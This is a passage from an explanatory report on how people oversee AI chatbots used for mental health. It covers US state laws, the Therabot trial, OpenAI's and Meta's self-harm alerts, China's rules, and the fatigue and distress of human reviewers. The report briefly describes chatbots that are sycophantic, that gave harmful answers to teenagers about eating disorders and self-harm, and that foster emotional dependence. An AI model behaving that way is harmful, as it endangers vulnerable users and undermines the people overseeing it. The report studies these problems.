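Penalties also differ by state. Nevada can fine a company up to $15,000 per violation. Vermont treats a company's violation as a breach of consumer protection law, so patients can sue. Rhode Island's Act sets penalties for breaches of confidentiality but no specific fine for letting an AI conduct therapy.

Published counts of these laws vary with what the compilers include. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts six, adding Utah but leaving out Colorado and Maine, because the list covers only laws that Moen could read in an official source. Sorting the laws by what they do gives the following count for late 2026:

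- Five states (Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont) ban businesses from offering AI therapy without a professional.
- One state (Colorado) limits how professionals use AI and what companies may claim, without banning the product itself.
- Two states (Tennessee and Nebraska) only restrict claims. Tennessee bans advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional. Nebraska's rule, which takes effect in 2027, bars chatbots from presenting themselves as designed to provide professional care, as Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* explains.
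- One state (Utah) permits mental health chatbots with disclosure.

The number of states that restrict claims would be higher if it included every companion chatbot law, because Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, list false claims about licensed services among those laws' common concerns. Missouri's legislature sent its governor a bill containing an AI therapy ban, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), but Missouri is not on Ruder's November list. California's governor vetoed a bill to stop AI from practising psychotherapy.

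### The Therabot trial

The best evidence on monitored conversation comes from Therabot, a chatbot that the psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson developed at Dartmouth College. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), it was the first mental health chatbot built on generative AI to produce clinical results in a published trial.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot in 210 American adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to use Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell after four weeks by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on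 the waiting list. By eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more with Therabot.

The waiting-list group improved too, so only about 3.5 of the 6.1 points can count as an effect of being in the Therabot group. Some of that effect may come from participants expecting to get better, since they knew whether they had the chatbot. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist or an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT.

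Clinicians and researchers monitored Therabot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four of the 106 users, although some may have needed more than one.

These figures partly support premise 4, that an overseer can notice problems in time. Staff clearly noticed some problems, including 13 bad replies that a chatbot working alone would have left uncorrected. But the figures do not show how many problems the staff missed, or whether the people they contacted would otherwise have come to harm. Everyone who used Therabot had the same monitoring, so the improvement in symptoms is evidence for the chatbot and staff combined and does not show how much the staff contributed.

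Testing the effect of clinician monitoring would require two groups using the same chatbot, with a clinician monitoring only one of them. No such trial seems to have been published. Scult and colleagues' account of Grow Therapy's coach covers far more conversations than the Therabot trial, but neither had a group that used the chatbot unmonitored. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the law professor Hank Greely writes that nobody can yet know whether AI might sometimes work better without a human in the loop.

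One obstacle is the number of participants needed. Suppose that one unmonitored user in 1,000 comes to serious harm during a trial, and that monitoring would halve the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group, over 400 times as many as used Therabot. They could use smaller groups if they measured something more common, such as how soon a person who mentions suicide talks to a human being. Leaving people in crisis unmonitored would be unethical, so both groups could have automatic alerts, while clinicians read the remaining conversations in only one group to test whether they catch problems the software misses.

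### What psychologists and federal advisers recommend

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) advises people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy. It says they may be useful as an "adjunct, not substitute" to continuing treatment with a professional. It also recommends that patients tell their therapists which tools they use, and that therapists ask. This could give a therapist some oversight of a general chatbot without access to its logs, as long as the patient answers honestly.

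The psychologists ask lawmakers for more modest measures than those in the Illinois Act. They want a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, better federal regulation, and evidence-based standards for each type of product. In the advisory, they direct their advice against relying on chatbots for therapy mainly to users and clinicians, and they do not ask states to prohibit monitored conversation.

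The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator, must authorise many medical devices before companies can sell them. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding, met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA had not yet authorised any. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, and then versions sold without a prescription or intended for children. Members were more open to the prescribed version, with a clinician involved, than to one that patients could buy and use alone.

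FDA review also depends on what a company says its product is for. The psychologists note that apps that make no medical claims aren't regulated as medical devices, even when people use them to cope with a mental illness. State bans on offering therapy have much the same gap, so a company can avoid both kinds of regulation by not calling its chatbot a treatment.

### Does therapy need a licensed person?

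Supporters of licensed oversight argue that therapists bring judgment and accountability. A therapist can notice a patient's tone of voice and body language, and challenge a patient whom a sycophantic chatbot would agree with. Therapists follow a code of ethics, must report certain dangers, and can lose their licence. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman argues in the Academy's publication that a human must always be in the loop, partly because AI has not proved able to evaluate its own workings without bias.

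These are good reasons to prefer a therapist to a chatbot, but weaker reasons to believe that a therapist can make a chatbot safe. An overseer reading a transcript can't see the patient's body language and reads the chatbot's reply only after it has been sent. Accountability also depends on state law. Illinois makes the professional fully responsible for the AI's outputs, including flaws that only the vendor could have fixed, which could make the therapist what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Rhode Island and Colorado protect professionals from blame for the vendor's failures, but a patient may then have to bring a claim against the vendor.

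Opponents of the bans reply that therapists are scarce. The American Psychological Association largely concedes this and attributes the demand for chatbots partly to a shortage of providers and a health care system that discourages them from accepting insurance. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. The Therabot trial gives some evidence of effectiveness, but staff monitored its participants, so any evidence of safety applies only to supervised use.

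Opponents also argue that bans drive people to general chatbots that no clinician monitors. *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy brief from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, reports that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults had used a language model for mental health purposes. But people used general chatbots this way before the bans and still do in states without them, so the figure does not show that bans increase such use. Researchers could test this by comparing changes in use in Illinois with changes in a neighbouring state that has no ban.

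Several contributors to the Academy's publication take positions between the two sides. Jacobson, who helped create Therabot, says that no generative AI is ready to treat patients by itself, and that the amount of oversight should depend on the evidence of safety. Greely would put the burden of proof on those promoting AI, but would no longer require human oversight if they met it. The psychologist Robert Levenson wants researchers to compare how often terrible outcomes occur with chatbots and with human therapists, since therapists also get tired and miss things. He adds that AI could check therapists' work, for example by reviewing recorded sessions for signs of suicide risk. The Illinois ban on using AI to detect mental states would probably prevent this.

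### A user with no affordable therapist

Suppose a woman in Illinois has depression, has no insurance and can't afford a therapist. The Act protects her from companies that sell chatbots as therapy, but it doesn't provide her with a therapist and contains no funding for care. She can still use a self-help app, find a peer support group or talk to ChatGPT. The Act removes the option of a therapy chatbot monitored by a clinician, which would have given her more oversight than ChatGPT does.

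In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Passes Committee*, state senator Judy Amabile says that some AI models falsely offer low-cost care and that patients deserve quality care from people. This is a strong argument if the ban leads the woman to a human therapist. If she cannot pay for one, she ends up with no care or with a general chatbot.

The Therabot trial is more relevant to her than to someone choosing between a chatbot and a therapist, because its comparison group was on a waiting list and she too would otherwise get no treatment. Its results suggest that a monitored chatbot would probably help her more than nothing, but they do not show that it would help her more than ChatGPT, which she might use instead.

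But the shortage of therapists also limits monitoring. Suppose one clinician oversees 100 people like her, each of whom has ten exchanges a day with the chatbot, and reading an exchange takes 30 seconds. Reading everything would take 58 hours a week. Seeing the same 100 people for 50 minutes each a week would take 83 hours, so full monitoring would save less than a third of the clinician's time. If software selected 5% of the exchanges, reading them would take about three hours a week. One clinician could then oversee many more people, but would depend on the software to choose the right exchanges. Illinois law might not allow the software to look for signs of distress.

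A ban on false claims would protect her without taking away any treatment that works. A ban on monitored conversation is harder to justify in her case. It makes sense if monitoring gives false assurance, as Green argued about government algorithms, but nobody has tested whether it does. Utah would let her use a mental health chatbot without requiring anyone to oversee her use. Rhode Island would require a treatment relationship that she cannot afford.

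Vermont offers a possible compromise by letting physicians prescribe or recommend FDA-authorised products. A single appointment might then give her access to a chatbot that regulators had examined, but only if the FDA had authorised a suitable one. It would still be unclear who, if anyone, would read her messages after the appointment.

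## Staff reviewers and emergency contacts in consumer chatbots

Most people who confide in a chatbot use one that no therapist supervises. If anyone notices that such a user is in danger, it will probably be a company employee, a friend or a relative. At some companies, software now picks out worrying conversations, an employee reads them, and the company alerts someone close to the user.

### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

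OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that the company began to roll out on 7 May 2026. It works as follows:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend, relative or carer, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can ask somebody else.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
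4. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that the company may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly, and suggests ways to begin.
5. A small team of specially trained people reviews the case, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message or in the app. It explains that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It links to expert advice but includes no chat details or transcript.

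Users can change or remove their contact at any time. OpenAI does not say whether removing the contact after the warning in step 4 would stop the notice.

An hour is quick for a human review, but the emergency contact may not see the notice until much later. If a man writes about suicide at three in the morning, a reviewer might approve the notice by four, but his sister might not read it until seven. OpenAI presents the feature as an addition to crisis lines and emergency services, not a replacement.

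The announcement contains no results, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any since. Useful figures would include how many people have enrolled, how many notices the company has sent and how many of those were justified. Setting up the feature may be challenging for someone in crisis, according to *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, September 2026). This would matter less if people enrolled while they were well, but to do that they would need to know the feature exists.

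### Alerts to parents

OpenAI based Trusted Contact on an earlier system for parents who link their account to a teenager's. Software looks for signs of acute distress, and trained reviewers decide whether to warn the parent, who does not see the conversation.

Meta introduced similar alerts in July 2026 for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* describes an AI system that identifies chats with its assistant, Meta AI, in which a teenager refers to hurting themselves, even subtly. For now, staff review every flagged chat before an alert goes out. They alert the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and Meta accepts that some alerts will be needless. Google's Gemini had no such alerts in early November 2026, but Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, reported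 that Google appeared to be building them.

Outside tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts have had mixed results. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes one that the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, ran in October 2026. Its researchers set up accounts for four fictional 13-year-olds in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Ireland, and linked each to a parent account. From each child's account, they asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse.

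The British and Irish parent accounts received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian accounts had still received none at least five days after testing ended. With only four accounts, this result is compatible with a true alert rate from 7% to 93%.

The test also can't show why two parents heard nothing. The software may have missed those conversations, or a reviewer may have read them and decided that the unconnected questions did not come from a child in danger. Either way, the same questions produced different results. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the method is not applied consistently across AI products.

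Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, received alerts only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. On new accounts, testers posing as teenagers talked about self-harm, suicide or eating problems, in some cases for an hour, and no alert went out. These results are hard to reconcile with the British and Irish alerts, which arrived within minutes on accounts set up for the test. Until the difference is explained, parents can't rely on the absence of an alert as evidence that their child is well.

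The alerts also monitor the teenager, not the chatbot. The Center's researchers judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers harmful, including half of the answers about eating disorders, but no parent received an alert on that topic. A parent may therefore never learn that the chatbot gave their child dangerous advice.

### Screening a million users

Any company that sends alerts has to find a few people in danger among many who are not. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) are at serious risk in a given week. OpenAI estimated the same share for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that the company's software flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). These last two figures are assumptions, not measurements of any real system.

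| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct (1,350 of 11,335). The software wrongly flags 1% of the people who are not at risk, but that group is so large that there are more than seven false alarms for each correct flag.

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, the week's flags take about 1,890 hours to read. That would require 63 reviewers, each spending 30 hours a week on this distressing work. At the same rate, a chatbot with a billion users would need 63,000 reviewers. OpenAI's team is small, so it presumably reviews far fewer cases per user, either because few people have enrolled or because its threshold is much stricter.

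Even a small staff shortage would cause long delays. About 67 flags arrive in an average hour, enough to keep 11 or 12 reviewers busy day and night. Ten reviewers could clear only 60 an hour, so after one day about 180 cases would be waiting, and a new one would wait three hours for review. Flags would also arrive unevenly, and the wait would be longest when the most people were in distress.

Staff would also read the private conversations of 9,985 people who were not at serious risk. If the company followed OpenAI's procedure, it would first warn each of them that it might contact their friend or relative.

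Unlike a radiologist, who reads the whole scan and can catch a bleed that the tool missed, these reviewers see only what the software has flagged, so they cannot find the 150 people it missed. They mainly help by stopping false alarms, and they can do that very well without being perfect. If they correctly judge 95% of the flagged people who are at risk and 95% of those who are not, the company sends about 1,780 notices, of which 72% are justified. Without reviewers, it would send 11,335, of which 12% would be justified. However, the reviewers would also wrongly dismiss about 68 people who are at risk.

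Meta's policy on ambiguous cases is to accept more false alarms in order to dismiss fewer real cases. If reviewers following it dismissed only 1% of the real cases but passed on 30% of the false ones, they would dismiss about 14 people at risk instead of 68. But only 31% of the alerts would be justified, and parents who had received a few needless alerts might take the next one less seriously.

A stricter setting would give reviewers less to read. With a specificity of 99.9%, the software would produce about 1,000 false alarms instead of nearly 10,000. Stricter settings usually miss more people, though. If sensitivity fell to 70%, about half the flags would be correct, but the software would miss 450 people instead of 150.

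### China's rules and the human takeover

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, at first proposed a more direct form of oversight, in which a person would take over the conversation. Its *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), published in December, invited public comment on draft rules for "anthropomorphic" AI services, which imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under Article 11 of the draft, if a user clearly raised the prospect of suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over and the provider would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

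The final rules, known as the Interim Measures, came out in April 2026. They took effect on 15 July, according to Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). They kept the draft's duty to contact someone but dropped its requirement that a human take over the conversation. In the unofficial English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, Article 13 requires providers to take "necessary intervention measures", such as offering assistance, and to contact the guardian or emergency contact promptly. The law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), lists the same duties and does not mention a takeover.

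The rules on safety assessments changed in the same way. The draft required companies to assess how they handled human takeovers, while the final text refers to "intervention management". A company can still intervene by bringing a person into the conversation, but the Measures do not require it to.

Singer and Sheehan (2026) report in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the scholar Jeremy Daum objected to the requirement before the government dropped it. Daum argued that if another person suddenly appeared in a sensitive conversation that the user thought was private, it could make the problem worse.

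The objection is plausible. A third of the people surveyed in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* had turned to a chatbot partly because they feared that people would judge them, and a stranger who has just read their messages is the sort of person they were avoiding. With false alarms, the stranger would also interrupt people who were in no danger. The draft's trigger was a clear statement about suicide or self-harm, so it might have caused fewer false alarms than the hypothetical detector above.

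On the other hand, nobody in that survey called a helpline afterwards, and a takeover would connect them with a person without their having to call. A company might keep much of this advantage by having the chatbot offer to bring in a trained person and letting the user decline. Daum's objection applies less to alerting a contact the user has named, since the user knows in advance who might be told.

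Practical difficulties may also have counted against the takeover. Singer and Sheehan call it "logistically complicated", and a company would need trained staff on duty at all hours who could join a conversation within minutes.

The draft Measures required contact details at registration only from minors and older users. Article 12 of the final Measures requires users generally to provide "necessary information" such as their age and their guardians or emergency contacts. If regulators read this strictly, every user of a companion chatbot in China will have a named contact, whereas OpenAI lets users choose whether to name one.

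In other respects the Measures are narrower or weaker. They cover only continuous emotional interaction and exclude services such as work assistants and question answering, so they may not protect someone who confides in a general chatbot. They set fines of at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation harms someone's life or health, although the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service.

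### Crisis referrals and break reminders

California and New York require less of companies. Their laws on companion chatbots rely on reminders and referrals to crisis services, and do not require a person to read a conversation or contact a relative. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese and American approaches and argues that the American laws let users decide what kind of relationship to have with an AI and intervene only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide. China's rules treat users as vulnerable and regulate the relationship itself.

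California's law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, and to refer them to suicide prevention resources if there is a danger of self-harm. Users can sue a company that breaks the law. Chatbots must also remind users to take a break after three hours of continuous use, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that this rule is for minors. If so, the lonely man would not be entitled to a reminder.

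| System | Trigger | Human review first | Who is contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | Signs of serious self-harm risk | Yes | An adult the user chose |
| ChatGPT's parental alerts | Signs that a teenager is in acute distress | Yes | The linked parent |
| Meta AI's parental alerts | Signs that a teenager may be at risk of suicide or self-harm | Yes, for now | The supervising parent |
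| China's Interim Measures | Clear intent to self-harm, another threat to life, or major financial loss | Not required | The guardian or emergency contact |
| California's SB 243 | Danger of self-harm | Not required | Nobody, but the user receives a referral |

China also requires companion services to prompt users, after two hours of continuous use, to pay attention to the time. The draft had gone further and required a prompt to pause. If a user shows signs of over-dependence or addiction, the service must display a conspicuous reminder that its content comes from an AI.

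No trial seems to have shown that either kind of reminder reduces emotional dependence. Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that nobody had tested the Chinese or the Californian model at scale. Reminders based on continuous use also miss people who spread their use across the day. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 90 minutes at a time before work, at lunch and at bedtime would never reach the limit.

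Users may already know that a chatbot is an AI when a pop-up reminds them. In the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, one woman told her chatbot that she felt sad to be confiding in an AI because she seemed to have nobody else. A reminder might have made her feel worse without giving her anyone to turn to.

Referrals can go wrong in a similar way. When another woman's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one, was beginning to hate herself and did not want to go on living like this. These are single cases, so they don't show how often reminders or referrals hurt people.

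Reminders cost little and reveal nothing to anyone else. Reminding users how long they have been talking may be more useful than reminding them that they are talking to an AI, since people can lose track of time. But reminders are a form of self-oversight, so they rely on the user to recognise the problem and act on it.

### Why dependence is harder to escalate than a crisis

All of these systems put users in contact with another person only in emergencies, so a lonely man could talk to his chatbot every night for years without setting off an alert.

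Software might detect some signs of his dependence. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three openly available AI models could find their 14 reliance behaviours in the donated conversations. For 12 of the 14, at least one combination of model and instructions met their standard. No combination found the other two, which were returning compulsively and expressing no need to talk to other people.

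Those two behaviours are among the closest matches to the compulsive and exclusive use that defines emotional over-reliance. However, the conversations contained only one example of the first and five of the second, so the failure is weak evidence that software can't detect them. The researchers who labelled the conversations also had trouble with compulsive returning, agreeing less about it than about any other reliance behaviour for which they could measure agreement.

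The 12 successes probably overstate how well a real monitor would work. The researchers tested each detector on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, but most of these behaviours are much rarer in real conversations. For example, users depended on the AI for comfort in 178 of 12,726 messages, or 1.4%.

If a detector finds 80% of the examples in such a test set and 80% of its flags are correct, it wrongly flags 5% of the other messages. At those rates, if only 1.4% of messages show the behaviour, fewer than one in five flags will be correct. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about their own figures. Real performance could be somewhat better, because half of the test messages without the behaviour were deliberately difficult examples. But the models could also see up to five messages before and after the one they were judging, and a live monitor would have to wait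 for the later ones.

Even with a perfect detector, the company would still have to decide what to do next. A clear statement of suicidal intent can justify immediate action because the user could die if the company waits, but calling a chatbot a friend or asking it for comfort after a bad day can't. Nguyen and colleagues sensibly recommend a graduated response to recurring behaviours, but a pattern that builds up over months has no obvious moment to involve another person, and the company would have to keep and analyse months of private messages to find the pattern.

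It is also unclear what the company would tell that person. A notice that self-harm came up gives the lonely man's sister a reason to ring him that night. A notice that he has asked a chatbot for comfort 40 times this month would reveal something he may be ashamed of, and she still wouldn't know whether the habit was harming him. The fact that he has stopped ringing her might be a more useful sign.

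The Chinese government seems to have had the same difficulty. Its draft Measures required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. Under the final Measures, a threat to life still leads to contact with another person, but the specific response to over-dependence is an on-screen reminder.

The Measures also try to prevent dependence by prohibiting services from pandering to users, encouraging emotional dependence or damaging users' real relationships. Providers may not aim to replace social interaction. These rules could help the lonely man without anybody having to notice him. They would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to distinguish a chatbot that encourages dependence from one that is merely pleasant to talk to.

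### Privacy, secrecy and unsafe homes

Critics can object that these systems amount to surveillance, because software has to analyse the conversations of everyone it covers and employees read some of them. Companies may reply that they store the conversations anyway, but they can still hold those conversations after the promises they made to users no longer apply.

Character.AI's developer filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to Brinsa, the lead bidder offered $10 million for assets including the app and its users' chats, on condition that a court allows the chats to be transferred without users' renewed consent. Stored conversations could be sold this way whether or not anyone oversees them, but monitoring for slow-building dependence would give companies a reason to keep more of them for longer.

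Monitoring could also lead users to hide their distress. Someone who expects an alert may write about suicide in vaguer terms, stop mentioning it or move to a chatbot without alerts. A warning like the one in Trusted Contact may teach users which statements to avoid, although contacting a friend without warning would be a worse breach of trust.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how common such hiding is. OpenAI could look for it by checking whether people mention suicide less often after they enrol or see a warning. A decrease would be hard to interpret, however, because it might also mean they felt better.

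An alert can also reach someone who is part of the problem. A participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study talked to her chatbot about a stepfather who violated family boundaries and a mother who did not support her. She was an adult, but a 15-year-old in the same position might have an account linked to her mother's. An alert without the transcript would keep the girl's complaints private, but her mother would still learn that she had discussed self-harm, and might insist on reading the conversation.

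Trusted Contact largely avoids this danger because adults choose their own contact. Teenagers cannot choose who receives ChatGPT's or Meta's parental alerts. Companies could let teenagers name another adult, such as a school counsellor, to receive alerts when home is unsafe. Reviewers could also withhold an alert if a teenager described abuse, but they would have to decide quickly and with only the teenager's account.

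Because enrolment is voluntary, the most isolated people may be the least likely to enrol. Trusted Contact suits people who plan ahead and have someone to ask. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, about a third of respondents said they had no access to a professional or a friend when they turned to a chatbot. A lonely person might still name a relative, but would have to explain to them why they wanted a contact.

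Requiring users to name an emergency contact, as in China, could cover people who would never volunteer one. It would help less if they had nobody suitable to name or gave a false number to register.

If a user has no emergency contact, a company can alert the emergency services. Meta is building a way to do this when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that a user of any age is at imminent risk of suicide. It already does so for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year. Meta did not report how many of those people were in danger or what happened when help arrived. A mistaken referral can send emergency responders to the home of someone who is not in danger, so a much larger share of these alerts needs to be correct than the 12% in the example.

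## The strain of overseeing

The staff who decide whether to alert a chatbot user's relative may spend much of their day reading about suicide. Human oversight can therefore protect users by moving a mental burden to the people who watch over them. This affects two premises of the argument for oversight. A worn-out overseer is less likely to notice a problem in time, and harm to overseers has to count against the good that their interventions do. The burden depends on the job:

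- Fatigue comes from watching for rare errors. A radiologist whose AI tool is nearly always right has to stay alert through hundreds of scans that need no correction.
- Overload comes from checking too much. A programmer who supervises several AI agents may have more output to judge than anyone could read properly.
- Distress comes from the material. A reviewer at a chatbot company reads what people write when they are thinking of killing themselves.

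### Watching for rare errors

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force by having people watch a pointer that moved in single steps and report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about tank crews, the participants' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

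This fall in detection is called the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* points out that the decrement does not appear in every study.

A tired watcher may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or less willing to report one. The chapter on tank crews concludes that the decline in performance is often due to reduced willingness to report, perhaps because people learn how rare signals are and start to demand more evidence. Demanding more evidence can be sensible when signals are rare, but it is wrong for a hospital whose priority is to avoid missing bleeds.

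Watching also feels harder than it looks. In one study the chapter describes, people's ratings of their own fatigue rose by 120% during a 40-minute watch. Other experiments found raised levels of stress hormones.

A more reliable AI system gives its overseer fewer errors to find, and people are more likely to miss what they rarely see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote did not help. If three independent reviewers each catch 80% of cancers, a majority vote catches 90%, but if each catches 48.9%, the vote catches only 48.4%. The students were not experts and were not checking an AI, so a radiologist's miss rate could be much lower.

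In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 participants fly a simulated aircraft while a program monitored it for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunctions the program missed. After about 20 minutes, they caught far fewer of these if the program's reliability had stayed constant than if it had kept changing. When they had no other tasks, however, they caught the program's failures very efficiently. This suggests that overseers need time set aside for checking.

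Scrutiny may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The share they approved rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same months.

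Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers would rightly approve more and find less to comment on. However, approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against this second explanation.

Better AI can also weaken the financial incentive to check. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses a reviewer whose pay depends only on whether the final output is correct. In a simple version, checking is worth the effort only if:

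bonus for a correct output ≥ cost of checking ÷ (AI's error rate × share of errors that checking catches)

Suppose checking an output takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and catches 80% of errors. For checking to be worth the effort, the bonus for accuracy must be at least $12.50 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $125 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and $1,250 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Radiologists also care about their patients, so they will not stop checking just because the bonus is too small. But the calculation shows why an employer should not rely on rewards for accuracy alone. Rewarding reviewers for catching planted errors would avoid the problem, because the employer decides how common those errors are.

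### Checking too much

In March 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers in the *Harvard Business Review*. They used the term "brain fry" for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of the workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

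*‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) states that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of those without it.

This consultancy survey relied on self-reports and cannot show that overseeing AI caused workers' fatigue. People with demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and be more tired. The question also combined use with oversight and covered any past experience of fatigue, so the 14% is not the share of overseers who are exhausted at any given time.

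Academic studies describe similar complaints but add little about how common they are. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) reports a field study in which engineers said that repeatedly evaluating and correcting AI output tired them. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 310 participants described mental strain from handling AI output, including exhaustion from checking it repeatedly. Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study of a 200-person technology firm, led by Berkeley researchers, in which AI tools increased employees' workload and burnout.

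AI does not always make checking more burdensome. The AI assistant that helped people review court files made them faster and more accurate. The Boston Consulting Group researchers report that brain fry is less common when AI takes over routine tasks.

These complaints don't show how many errors an overloaded person misses, and overseers may not know how many they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. They often missed these defects while feeling highly confident.

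### Reading disturbing material

The best evidence on distress comes from content moderators, who decide whether to remove violent, hateful or abusive posts from online platforms. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 166 moderators working for international contractors and a smaller group in the United States. About 26% of moderators in each sample scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 42% to 49% did so for probable depression.

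These scores come from questionnaires and are not diagnoses, but trained interviewers also assessed the American participants. Moderators had much more severe PTSD symptoms than a comparison group of data labellers and technical-support workers, and were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. The two American groups totalled only 45 people, so the true ratio could be very different. Still, the comparison suggests that the harm comes from the disturbing material or the conditions of moderation rather than from data work in general.

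Content moderators who are suffering may be more likely to answer surveys about their mental health. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reduced this problem by surveying 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. It found moderate to severe distress in 24% of them, compared with 35% in earlier research that recruited moderators anonymously online. The company's moderators were also younger and newer to the job, which may explain some of the difference.

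Other data workers may face more of this material as AI improves. *Locating Risk* (2025) reports that companies increasingly automate routine labelling and leave people with tasks involving hate speech or trauma. Some workers also test AI models by prompting them to produce harmful content. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this work carries its own risks, because the tester helps create the disturbing scene.

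No study seems to have measured symptoms among staff who read suicidal conversations for chatbot companies. Their work could be easier than content moderation because they read text and may rarely see graphic images, or harder because the person in danger is still alive and may need help within the hour.

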